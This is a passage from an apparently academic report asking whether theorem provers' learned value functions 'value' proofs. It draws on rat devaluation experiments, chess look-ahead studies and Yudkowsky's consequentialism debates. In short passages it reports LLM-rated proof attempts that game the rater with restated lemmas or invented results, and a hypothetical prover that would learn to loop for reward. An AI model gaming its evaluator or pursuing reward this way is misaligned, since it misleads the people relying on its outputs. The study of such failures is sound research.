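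The full version can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, and its copies of Gemini share a database of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks these proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The program converts the rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and uses them to choose which unfinished proofs to show the copies. Tsoukalas and colleagues added the ratings because Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, and their search needed a way to compare unfinished ones.

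Elo ratings and the score in *Compile to Compress* have nearly the same mathematics, because in both the difference between two numbers gives the chance that one attempt beats the other. A verified proof decides the comparisons in *Compile to Compress*, but in AlphaProof Nexus a language model decides them, and its judgments could be badly wrong. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated attempts at a sample of unsolved problems, many had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem. Others relied on supposedly known results that didn't exist. A value function trained on outcomes might have learned to give such attempts low scores, since they rarely lead to a proof.

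The full version solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Erdős and his collaborators. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the simpler versions on those nine problems, and the basic version solved them all. It cost two to five times as much as the full version on problems 125 and 138, but about half as much on the other seven. The full version's savings on problem 125 may not be due to the ratings, because a version with AlphaProof but no ratings also cost less than the basic version there.

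The full version had already solved all nine problems, so the test couldn't reveal any that only the basic version can solve. The basic version also had 100 attempts at each problem. Still, its success is more impressive because the selection favoured the full version.

The language model mattered more than the evaluator. AlphaProof's own tree search, which has a value function trained on outcomes, solved none of the nine problems. The basic version also solved none when it used smaller Gemini models. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full version for their main run because simple loops were then performing poorly on competition benchmarks. They credit the basic version's later success to better language models and Lean's feedback, and think the full version's remaining advantage may shrink.

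A strong prover can therefore find hard proofs without a separate evaluator, at least when it can make many attempts. In several of these systems, the evaluator mainly reduced the amount of search, which can produce more proofs when search is limited. A learned score can matter more in a step-by-step search with a weaker policy, as it did in HTPS.

The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus may still evaluate its chances of success, because the model that writes the proofs also comments on them. In one published record of a version with access to AlphaProof working on problem 125, AlphaProof failed to prove a lemma. Gemini wrote that the lemma was "too monolithic" and split it into smaller ones, which AlphaProof proved after several more edits. Gemini judged which approach would succeed in the same text that proposed the next step. Removing the ratings and the value function doesn't remove this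 kind of judgement, so the comparisons can't establish whether a prover could do without it.

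## Testing whether a score follows a change of outcome

Outcome devaluation, a method psychologists have used on animals for more than forty years, could test whether the scores from a prover's evaluator depend on outcomes. Removing the evaluator shows only how much the search relies on it.

### Outcome devaluation in animals

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food might press because it expects the food and wants it. Or past rewards might have left it with a tendency to press whenever it sees the lever, without expecting anything. Drummond and Niv (2024) trace the first account to the psychologist Edward Tolman and the second to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. Both accounts predict that the rat will press as long as it wants the food and the lever delivers it. Tolman's account also predicts that the rat will press less if it stops wanting the food or the lever stops delivering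 it.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one kind of food for pressing a lever and another kind for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, write that the earned food was sucrose pellets and that an injection of lithium chloride made the rats ill. When both groups could press the lever again, but got no food for it, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

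The control group is necessary because a rat that has recently been ill might press less for that reason alone. Testing without food matters even more, because getting a pellet it now disliked after a press could have weakened the rat's habit directly. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

Researchers can also devalue a food by letting the animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse had two tests without rewards. Before one test it could drink the flavour it had worked for, and before the other it could drink a flavour it had received only outside training. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one.

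### Cached values and look-ahead

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain these results with two ways of computing an action's value. In their simplest example, a rat presses a lever, which drops a pellet into a tray, and then goes to the tray to get it.

A look-ahead system stores what each action leads to. It calculates the value of pressing the lever from those steps: pressing delivers a pellet, going to the tray obtains it, and the pellet is worth 1. If illness makes the pellet worth 0, the same calculation gives 0. A caching system stores only the number 1 for pressing the lever, with no record that it came from pellets, so the number is still 1 after the illness. It falls only when the rat presses again and finds the result worthless.

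After moderate training, rats press a lever less when the food it delivers loses its value. After extensive training, they keep pressing at nearly the old rate, unless they have learned two actions for two different foods. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. So each rat seems to have two systems, only one of which is sensitive to devaluation.

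Daw and colleagues think the brain uses both look-ahead and stored values because they make different errors. With look-ahead, one new observation immediately changes the value of every action that leads to it, but following a long chain of predictions takes effort and adds error at each step. Recalling a stored value is easy, but stored values take longer to learn, because the system learns each one partly from the stored value of the next step. In their model, the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. After long training on a simple task, the stored value is the less uncertain one for actions several steps from the reward.

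A prover's value function is a cache in this sense, and HTPS learns it from later estimates in the same way. Unlike the rat's cache in this model, which covers only a few situations, a prover's network can score a goal it has never seen. However, OpenAI's Lean scores transferred only weakly to competition problems.

How an action responds to a change in the reward's value also depends on its distance from the reward. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sucrose, then made half of them ill immediately afterwards and the others six hours later, too late for the illness to devalue the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats made ill immediately performed the second action less often, but not the first. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sucrose again after the illness also performed the first action less. Parts of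 a learned sequence can therefore respond differently to the same change, and the earlier part may need new experience to respond.

### Planning that ends in cached values

Daw and colleagues treat the two systems as competitors. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people combine them in a single calculation, which they call plan-until-habit. A person looks ahead k steps, adds up the rewards along the way, and uses a cached value for everything after that. With k = 3, the value of action a in state s is

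Q(s,a) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ × Q_habit(s′,a′)

The r terms are the predicted rewards of the three steps, γ is the discount, and s′ and a′ are the state and action where the look-ahead stops. The person relies on habit alone if k is 0, and doesn't use the cached value if k is large enough to reach the end.

To test this, Keramati and colleagues had people make two choices in a row. The first led to one of two middle states, and the second led from there to one of four final states. One final state held a point, which stayed there for about five trials before moving. Each choice led to its usual destination 70% of the time.

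Suppose a person's two choices both have unusual results and the person finds the point. Someone who plans all the way repeats the first choice, because it usually leads to the middle state from which the final state with the point is easiest to reach. Someone who plans one step and then uses a cached value switches to the other first choice, because it usually leads to the middle state that just led to the point. If only the second choice has an unusual result, the person who plans all the way switches and the person who plans one step repeats the first choice. Someone acting purely from habit repeats the first choice in both cases.

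Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, the model that best fitted the first choices mixed full planning with plan-until-habit and included no pure habit. The group with less time relied more on plan-until-habit. One-step planners needed the cached value because the first step never earns a point. Without a cached value for the middle states, someone who looked one step ahead would have no reason to prefer either choice.

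Proof search has the same problem, because a few tactics rarely finish a hard proof. A value function solves it in much the same way. QEDCartographer adds the steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps remaining. This is Keramati and colleagues' formula with a reward of −1 per step and no discount. HTPS gives no reward for intermediate steps and passes the value of the last goals back to the theorem.

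A person predicts the next few steps from memory and may be wrong, whereas a prover runs each tactic through the verifier and gets the actual result, so the explicit part of the calculation is more reliable in a prover. Provers also search some branches more deeply than others. The scores help decide which branches to extend, so an outdated score affects both the estimate at the end of a branch and whether the prover explores that branch at all.

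### Banning a tactic

Outcome devaluation is easy to adapt to a prover as a thought experiment. Suppose a proof can begin with tactic X or tactic Y. X usually leads to a three-step proof: X, a rearrangement, and an automation tactic that closes the goal. Y leads to a six-step proof without automation. The value function estimates that 2 steps remain after X and 5 after Y. The search adds the steps already taken, which gives totals of 3 through X and 6 through Y, and extends the path with the lowest total. It finishes the proof through X after three expansions.

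Now the verifier starts rejecting the automation tactic. The network's weights and input haven't changed, so it still gives the two goals 2 and 5, and the search still starts with X. Suppose the policy proposes four rearrangements for X. Each leaves a goal that looks one step from the end, so the search expands all four, and the verifier rejects the automation tactic every time. The policy keeps rearranging each goal into another that looks one step from the end, so the totals for these paths rise to 4, 5 and finally 6, the same as for Y. If the search breaks the tie in favour of Y, it has made 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 expansions under X, and it finishes the proof through Y in five more.

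The table compares this with a prover whose network has learned that X no longer works.

| | Before the ban | After the ban, old scores | After the ban, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated steps through X | 3 | 3 | No proof expected |
| Estimated steps through Y | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| First branch the search extends | X | X | Y |
| Expansions under X | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| Expansions under Y | 0 | 5 | 5 |
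| All expansions, including the theorem | 3 | 19 | 6 |

The network is insensitive to the change, since neither estimate moves. The prover as a whole still responds, because after 13 wasted expansions it switches to Y without any retraining. Training on variants of the problem, as AlphaProof does, might eventually correct the scores as well, but the network would have to relearn them.

Whether the whole prover still finds a proof depends on its search and its budget. With a limit of 15 expansions, it would fail to prove the theorem. If each goal allowed four further rearrangements instead of one, the search would make 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 expansions before turning to Y. GPT-f's outcome score could make this delay much longer, because it doesn't count steps. If it gives every rearranged goal a 95% chance of closing and the goal left by Y an 80% chance, the search can keep rearranging until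 its budget runs out. HTPS would recover quickly if the policy proposed no further rearrangements. It would mark the four goals as invalid and pass a value of 0 back to X after five expansions.

This test is arguably easier than the one the rats faced, because the search receives every rejection from the verifier, whereas the rats had to change their behaviour without seeing the new outcome. Whether this matters depends on whether running a tactic counts as an action. If it does, the prover detects the ban by trial and error during the test. But no tactic is final until the prover returns a complete proof, so running one is also like working out a chess move before playing it. On that view, the rejections are part of the look-ahead, and the proof through Y is the behaviour to judge. I find it more useful to record both the first branch the search extends, which is still X, and the proof it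 returns.

Banning a tactic is also closer to breaking the lever than to spoiling the food, because in Drummond and Niv's terms it changes whether an action leads to the outcome, while a finished proof is worth as much as before. To devalue the outcome, the designers could let the verifier keep accepting the automation tactic but throw away every proof that uses it. The search would then find the three-step proof through X, stop, and return that worthless proof. It would never try Y, because the verifier's responses would not reflect the change. So a prover that adapts to a change in what the verifier accepts can still fail to respond to a change in what its users want.

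The prover experiments covered so far vary the training targets, the budget or the search. None of them removes a tactic after training and compares the scores before and after, so they don't show how many expansions a real prover would waste. The test should take little compute, since it needs no training. A good version would copy Adams and Dickinson's control group by also banning a tactic that the policy often proposes but neither proof needs. If that ban caused as much disruption, the wasted expansions under X would have little to do with the lost outcome.

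### Chess without search

So far, this report has treated the network's score as a record of stored results and the search as the part that looks ahead. But the network might also work through several future steps across its many layers. The best evidence on this comes from chess, where the rules are simple and strong programs can supply the correct next moves.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to predict the chance of winning as estimated by Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. They took positions from 10 million online games and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. Their largest network has 270 million parameters. To play, it scores each legal move once and picks the move with the highest score.

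The network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Memorization can't explain its results on chess puzzles, since only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. The table compares it with other programs, including AlphaZero and its open-source relative Leela Chess Zero. The Elo ratings come from a tournament among the programs.

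| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

A score can therefore replace much of the search, but not all of it, since search adds more than 400 points to both AlphaZero and Leela. The training labels also came from a search, much like HTPS's soft targets. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which presents a network from the Leela project, describes the work of Ruoss and colleagues as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network.

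Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it takes, so in winning positions the network sometimes switches between different ways to win and can end up with a draw. GPT-f's outcome score has the same defect. The network also can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, because its input leaves out the earlier moves. Ruoss and colleagues fixed both problems with checks outside the network.

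### Look-ahead inside a network

Strong play doesn't show how a network chooses its moves, so Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the inside of Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal values, or activations, for each of the 64 squares. The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

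To test this, they made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed position. Replacing the activations for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) in a middle layer lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would cut a 50% probability to 13%. Among squares not involved in the first move, the third move, or the change to the position, even the largest effect in each puzzle was much smaller on average.

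They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, switching off that connection had an effect large enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. Finally, they trained a small model, called a probe, to read the third move from Leela's activations. It identified the square where that move lands with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same method on an untrained copy of Leela. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, but the other two experiments change Leela's choice directly.

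Jenner and colleagues looked for only one line of play, and left open whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which Leela gives about equal probability. Interfering with the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it were comparing them. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and weak signs of an effect from the seventh. But different components mattered in different kinds of position, and Cruz concludes that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

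Even when a network does look ahead, its output may not follow the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each of Leela's layers into a choice of move. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the correct move but the final output was wrong. Using Jenner and colleagues' methods, they still found information about the correct continuation in these puzzles, and this information still affected the probability of the correct move. The later layers had shifted towards safer moves. The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and Leela chose a quiet move instead in 68%. When they adjusted the activations to counteract the shift towards safer moves, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

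Leela also has a value function, which shares most of its layers with the policy. In 97% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move as better than the one after the policy's move. Picking the move whose resulting position scored best would therefore have corrected most of the errors. This is some evidence that a value function can add information even when it shares nearly all of its computation with the policy.

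### From chess to proofs

These experiments make it harder to argue that a single forward pass can't involve look-ahead, but they give no direct evidence that a prover's value function looks ahead. Jenner et al. and Cruz studied how Leela chooses moves, not how it scores positions. They also selected puzzles with clear winning lines, and Jenner et al. caution that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

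Looking ahead would also be harder in proofs than in chess. A chess move changes a few squares in a way that the network can learn exactly, whereas one call to an automation tactic may run a long search. The network would have to predict whether that search succeeds in order to look past the call. The methods are also difficult to transfer from chess, where researchers can look for information at the square where a future move lands, because the goals that a future tactic will create have no fixed place in the text of the current goal.

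Internal look-ahead wouldn't make the score respond to the ban either. Suppose the network represents the whole three-step proof through X and bases its estimate on that. It learned during training what the automation tactic does, and its input doesn't mention the ban, so it would look ahead to a proof that no longer works. Cruz suggests testing Leela on chess with slightly different rules, which would show whether its look-ahead has the same limitation.

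Unlike the ban, the altered positions used by Jenner and colleagues appear in the network's input, and a similar test would work on a prover's value function. The goal a − b = a is easy to prove under the assumption b = 0. Changing one character, to b = 1, makes the goal false for every positive a. A network whose score depends mostly on the form of a goal would score both versions similarly. Testing many such pairs, including some whose false goal is several steps from an obvious contradiction, would show how far ahead the score can reflect that a line of work no longer leads to a proof.

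## Whether a prover's score counts as valuing an outcome

Experiments can show which changes a prover's score responds to. But people who agree about how a prover works can still disagree about whether its score values an outcome, because they may mean different things by "valuing." Several meanings of the word appear in Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue and in a later conversation between Yudkowsky and the writer Scott Alexander.

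### Search and shallow patterns

In his dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky describes consequentialist problems as searches for an input that leads to a high-scoring result, where one function computes the result from the input and another scores it. Tactic-by-tactic proof search nearly fits this description. The input is a tactic, the verifier computes the goals that remain after the tactic is applied, and the value function scores those goals. But the value function is scoring an unfinished proof rather than a final result.

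Ngo expected that systems trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals, so such a system could understand the world better than people do and still be less of an agent. In mathematics, he imagined a system that understands the subject more deeply than people do.

Yudkowsky granted the narrower point that a "shallow mind" might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers with a + b = c. It would use self-play to memorize a huge number of shallow patterns in proofs, and it would search very deeply, but it would never abstract mathematics the way people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

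AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced almost three years later, resembles this sketch, though it is unclear whether its patterns are shallow in his sense. Ngo and Yudkowsky roughly agreed that shallowness can be tested by trying an example slightly outside the training data and seeing whether the system fails. By this test, the learned score in OpenAI's Lean prover looks fairly shallow, since it added almost nothing on competition problems when the prover had a single attempt at each. But the score may have had few chances to help there.

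Yudkowsky still thought that mathematical ability was closer to other abilities than Ngo supposed. People prove theorems with reasoning that their ancestors used to chip stone tools and to deal with one another. He compared a narrow AI to a system trained to drive red cars, which would also be able to drive blue ones. But he expected provers to generalize to dangerous abilities more slowly than most systems, especially if a shallow network recognized patterns and a separate process did the search. His claim is about what stronger systems may learn, and someone can accept it without thinking that a current prover's score counts as valuing anything.

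### The cat's brain

Ngo gave the visual cortex as an example of impressive cognition that recognizes patterns without searching for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed that this was plausible, but noted that no animal consists only of a visual cortex. He called the whole cat a "baby consequentialist" because it still gets the mouse when the situation varies.

It is harder to say which parts of the cat are responsible. In Yudkowsky's account, when a cat fails to catch a mouse, the failure may adjust small parts of its brain. The cat later uses those parts as a lookup, with no obvious search at that moment. The lookups all point towards catching mice because earlier attempts adjusted them that way. To the extent that failures don't adjust the visual cortex, he said, it isn't part of this loop. He also warned against concluding that an animal has no consequentialism because none can be found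 in any single neuron.

A prover's value function is a lookup of this kind. Failed attempts adjust GPT-f's network through the N labels, so by this criterion the network is part of the loop, even though it runs no search when it scores a goal. NanoProof's critic is a less clear case because it trains only on finished proofs. A failed search never adjusts it, but the depth of a successful proof does.

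BFS-Prover has no value function, but it meets the same criterion because ByteDance retrained its policy on proofs found in its own searches. Being part of a loop of search and retraining therefore doesn't distinguish a value function from a policy.

Ngo suggested that animals have three levels of consequentialism: evolution, reinforcement learning and planning. Yudkowsky described the last two as kinds of local rule that evolution had produced, rather than as levels. One kind learns from success or failure, and the other searches through imagined plans. A prover such as HTPS has both, the first in its training and the second in its tree search.

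### AlphaGo and the blender

Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed how an AI trained to play Minecraft, a video game with many possible achievements, would work internally. Yudkowsky imagined a system built like AlphaGo, with a policy network, a value network and a tree search. The value network would estimate which achievements the system could probably reach from a particular state, and how quickly, given its policy and how well its search works. If the network estimated anything else, training could correct it, as long as the difference showed up in the training environments.

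This is nearly the definition of V(s), including its dependence on the policy and the search. The proviso matters for provers too, because training can't correct errors caused by later changes to the verifier. Yudkowsky likewise expected that an intelligent adversary could find game positions where the value network was badly wrong.

Yudkowsky told Alexander that programs like AlphaGo are more consequentialist than people are most of the time, because tree search is such a large part of them. He thought GPT-2, an early language model, was far less consequentialist than a person. Alexander objected that GPT-2 imitates text very consistently, so imitation might count as its goal. Yudkowsky replied that a blender may be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. He would be more inclined to say a blender had this goal if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter and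 broke into the fridge for apples, and did this in different houses. It would then be reaching the same result from different starting points, which is improbable unless something is steering toward that result.

A whole prover does this to some degree. It reaches proofs from thousands of different theorems, and when one tactic fails, it can reach a proof with another. The value network only returns a number for each state, so it does not reach a proof on its own.

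Yudkowsky called AlphaGo "relatively narrowly consequentialist" and added that a program that matched its strength by brute-force tree search would be more purely consequentialist about Go. If the same is true of provers, a learned score makes a prover of a given strength less purely consequentialist, because it replaces search that the prover would otherwise need. That would count against the view that the score is the most consequentialist part of the program.

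### The case for yes

Planning can be divided into proposing a plan, predicting its result, and judging the predicted result. If that result is poor, the planner changes the plan and tries again. In tactic-by-tactic provers, the policy proposes a step, the verifier computes its immediate result, and the value function scores that result. So the value function has the same role as preferences in a human planner.

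The training of a prover's score supports the view that it counts as valuing an outcome, because the labels come from how proof attempts ended. The score's effect on the search also supports this view, since Evariste proved fewer theorems without it.

The score also replaces a calculation that most people would describe as weighing outcomes. Suppose a prover followed two branches to the end, found a three-step proof on one and a six-step proof on the other, and chose the first because it was shorter. It would be natural to say that the prover favours short proofs. Now suppose a network estimates the lengths as 3 and 6 without following either branch. The prover makes the same choice for the same reason, using numbers from a different source. If estimating the lengths meant that the prover no longer valued short proofs, then a chess master who sees at a glance that a position is won would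 value winning less than a beginner who has to work it out.

The comparison with the chess master is only partly convincing. A master who learns that a rule has changed can reconsider a familiar position at once, whereas a prover's network keeps giving the old score until it is trained further.

The case is also stronger when the score has more influence on the search. It is much stronger for NanoProof, whose critic largely determines which tactic the search follows, than for VERITAS, whose critic had few partial proofs to rank.

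### Prediction and preference

A value function might predict proofs without favouring them, just as a meteorologist can forecast rain without wanting it. A teacher who wanted very hard exercises could put GPT-f's network to the opposite use and look for the statements with the lowest scores. This would change the rule for using the scores but leave the weights the same.

Within a single search, Reap uses its estimates to favour the tactic that seems closest to a proof and then the goal that seems farthest from one. Reap's designers wrote the rules that determine whether a large estimate makes the search more or less likely to pursue an option. Since the same number has opposite effects at two points in the program, it can't be a preference on its own.

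The network predicts something that people chose to count, but this doesn't show that the network itself values it. A surveyor who estimates house prices also predicts something that other people value. The designers' preferences do make the network's output less neutral than a weather forecast. For example, the rankings of OpenAI's proof-size score depend on the payoffs that Polu and colleagues chose, as well as on the probabilities and the proof lengths.

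Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by saying that a belief that doesn't match the facts should change, whereas a desire that doesn't match them is a reason to change the facts. During training, a value function is like a belief, because its scores change to match the results of proof attempts. During search, the prover changes which states it reaches to get better scores, much as a person acts on a desire. *Reinforcement learning* (2022), a guide for philosophers of mind, argues that principles from reinforcement learning can shape debates about what desire is. Provers are a useful case for those debates because the belief-like part is in the network, while the rule for acting on it is in ordinary code.

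Confusing value with reward can also lead to bad behavior. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, warn that reward functions often mix terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which are only means to something else. A prover's high score marks an unfinished proof as a good means to a finished one. Suppose designers mistakenly gave a prover its own score as a reward at every step. If a state scores 0.9 and a looping tactic leads back to it, ten loops give a total reward of 9, while a finished proof gives 1. A prover trained to maximize this total would learn to loop. GPT-f has no such incentive to loop, because it uses the score only to order its queue and stops when it has a proof.

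### The network and the whole prover

If the rule "take the highest score" supplies the preference, the valuing seems to belong to the whole prover. But the rule the network lacks is very short. Sorting GPT-f's search queue by score takes little more than a line of code, while the network that produces the scores has hundreds of millions of parameters.

Ngo and Yudkowsky debated a similar distinction. Ngo imagined a system that is given a hypothetical situation and writes a plan for reaching a goal in it. He thought this differed from an agent that is trying to achieve something in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea of such a planner was coherent and that the planner might be somewhat safer. But he argued that anyone could make it dangerous, without changing its internals, by giving it the real world as its hypothetical situation. He thought the danger came from the structure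 of planning, not from whether the system cares about reality.

A value function is less like an agent than Ngo's planner is, because it returns a score and no plan, but a similar argument applies. Most of what makes a guided search effective may be in the network, although the network has no aim until someone adds the search rule. A prover's ability and its valuing can therefore be located in different parts of the system.

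Yudkowsky would probably not have cared much about the first question. He told Ngo that "consequentialist" describes the work, not the system that does it. A time machine that happened to output successful plans would be doing consequentialist work without any cognition. On this view, finding a hard proof is consequentialist work however a prover does it, so AlphaProof and Seed-Prover, which writes whole proofs, both do consequentialist work. We therefore can't use this view to decide whether a value function adds anything.

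The system being assessed could also include the process that trains the prover. In his conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky described the process that trained GPT-2 as a larger system that is "sort of consequentialist". The description fits a prover's training loop better, because the loop runs attempts, checks their results and adjusts the networks accordingly. When AlphaProof trains on variants of a contest problem while still trying to solve the original, the training loop is part of the running prover.

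### Training on an outcome and aiming at it

Even if the whole prover aims at something, that may not be the outcome in the training labels. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that a system trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value its reward signal primarily and for its own sake. A reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so rewarding a robot for picking up trash reinforces its routines for recognizing trash, seeking it out and putting it away. Turner also objects to treating the reward as a statement of how good each outcome is.

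*Reward is the optimization target*, a response to Turner, agrees with a narrower version of the claim, which is that running a policy trained by current methods doesn't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize the reward function. Some systems may still do so, and provers with an explicit search are good candidates.

Turner's argument applies less directly to value functions than to policies. A policy gets a reward for what it did, but its output doesn't represent the reward. A value function's output is an estimate of the return, so training compares it directly with the outcome. But training can still produce an accurate estimate that depends on something merely correlated with the outcome. If goals with few symbols are usually easy to close, the network may rely on their length. The Lean prover's network takes theorem names as input, and it may have learned to associate certain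 kinds of names with easy theorems.

Search can correct such mistakes. When the prover expands a goal that scored well only because it was short, the goals below it may score badly, and in HTPS these lower values pass back up the tree. If a search followed every branch to its end, verified results would replace all the network's estimates, so its errors would no longer matter and the network would serve only to save time.

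Real provers are far from this limit, and learned scores alone determine whether most branches are explored. Even unlimited search wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an unprovable goal can have endless continuations that never settle whether it is provable. How much actual outcomes guide the search, rather than the network's scores, therefore depends on the search budget and on how much of the tree ends in solved or invalid goals.

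Turner's warning applies fully to the score but much less to the whole program, because part of the prover's aim doesn't depend on what its network learned. The designers programmed the search to stop when the verifier accepts a proof. A network that had learned to score goals by their length could affect which proof the search finds, how soon, and whether it finds one within the budget, but it couldn't make the search accept a short unproved goal as a success.

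### Formal and worldly outcomes

A verified proof is an event in a formal search, and someone might reserve "valuing an outcome" for states of the wider world. Ngo drew a similar distinction between solving intellectual problems and achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every AI output has effects in the world.

That reply is true of provers, but it doesn't show that their scores are about those effects. News outlets reported an olympiad proof by AlphaProof, but the training label for a state would have been the same if nobody had read the proof.

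Yudkowsky accepted that the restriction to formal results matters. He told Ngo that science is harder to make safe than theorem proving, partly because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world. Designing an experiment also requires searching for set-ups that have particular effects. Pure mathematics that doesn't describe real-world objects involves neither.

*A case for AI alignment being difficult* distinguishes how far an aim extends in space from how far it extends in time. Space exploration extends far in both. Proving hard theorems extends little or not at all in space but further in time, because the prover has to choose its present thoughts for the sake of later ones. The essay qualifies this for cases where the choice of theorems depends on the real world. If a company used a prover to check its software, for example, knowing what the company made could help predict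 which lemmas would be useful.

So a value function can be about the future of a proof attempt without being about the world outside it. Yudkowsky's description of AlphaGo as a narrow consequentialist is consistent with this, since he attributed AlphaGo's weakness mostly to the narrow range of things it is consequentialist about.

However, the formal outcome isn't entirely independent of the physical machine. Software faults caused Evariste's proof of 2 = 3 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's incomplete proofs to be counted as successes. A score trained on such results would predict whether a particular program accepts the text, not whether the statement is true. If designers set the search budget in seconds, a faster computer would also change which goals the prover closes in time, and therefore the labels. Both dependencies on the world are small, and neither gives the network any information about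 it.

### When the claim becomes trivial

Under a loose enough definition of valuing, almost anything values outcomes. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is colder than its setting. It brings the room to the same temperature from many starting points, so it passes a weak version of Yudkowsky's blender test. If "the prover values proofs" means no more than "the thermostat values 20 degrees", there is little to dispute.

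A prover can be a trivial case too, such as a program that always expands the goal with the fewest symbols. The number of symbols is probably related to the length of the remaining proof, and it would steer the search, but hardly anyone would say that the count values proofs.

This program and GPT-f differ in where their scores come from. If short goals turned out to be the hardest, further training would change GPT-f's scores, but the symbol count would still favour short goals. Systems also differ in the variety of obstacles they can get past. A thermostat has one response to one kind of disturbance, whereas a prover combines thousands of different tactics depending on the theorem. Both differences are matters of degree, so the claim that a prover values proofs is informative only with some account of which changes the prover would adapt to.

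### Agency in reinforcement learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from labelled examples, are not. Both kinds learn to select outputs in response to inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. Butlin distinguishes them because reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of an output, and so produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on their later inputs.

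By Butlin's condition, a prover's value network isn't an agent, but the trained prover as a whole plausibly is. The idea of a value function comes from reinforcement learning, but designers usually train the network by supervised learning, as with GPT-f's P and N labels. The network's scores affect which goals the search reaches next, but training doesn't reward the network for those effects. The whole prover comes closer to meeting the condition, because each tactic determines the goals the prover faces next, and retraining favours tactics that led to finished proofs.

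Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search forwards using a model of their environment are capable of something one may reasonably call action for reasons. A prover with a tree search is in this second group if running a tactic counts as look-ahead, because the verifier then serves as a perfect model. But if running a tactic counts as an action, the verifier is the environment and the prover has no model of it.

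*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that all agency requires a similar ability, that of making counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. A value function that scores states has no actions to model. The search comes closer when it compares the goals that each of 32 tactics would leave, but it models only one step in detail and relies on the value function's score for the rest.

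The table applies this section's definitions to a prover whose search uses a score learned from results. The second column shows whether each definition depends on what the score predicts (content), whether the score affects choices (role), or whether a change in the outcome changes the result (sensitivity).

| What "valuing an outcome" requires | Question | Network alone | Whole prover |
|---|---|---|---|
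| Estimating how attempts will end | Content | Yes | Yes |
| Past success or failure shaped the response | Content | Yes | Yes |
| Favouring some results over others | Role | No | Yes |
| Exploiting the later effects of one's outputs, as in Butlin's account of agents | Role | No | Probably |
| Searching forwards with a model, as in Butlin's action for reasons | Role | No, unless it looks ahead internally | Yes, if the verifier counts as a model |
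| Making counterfactual models of one's actions | Role | No | Partly |
| Reaching the same result despite obstacles | Sensitivity | No | Yes, within its budget |
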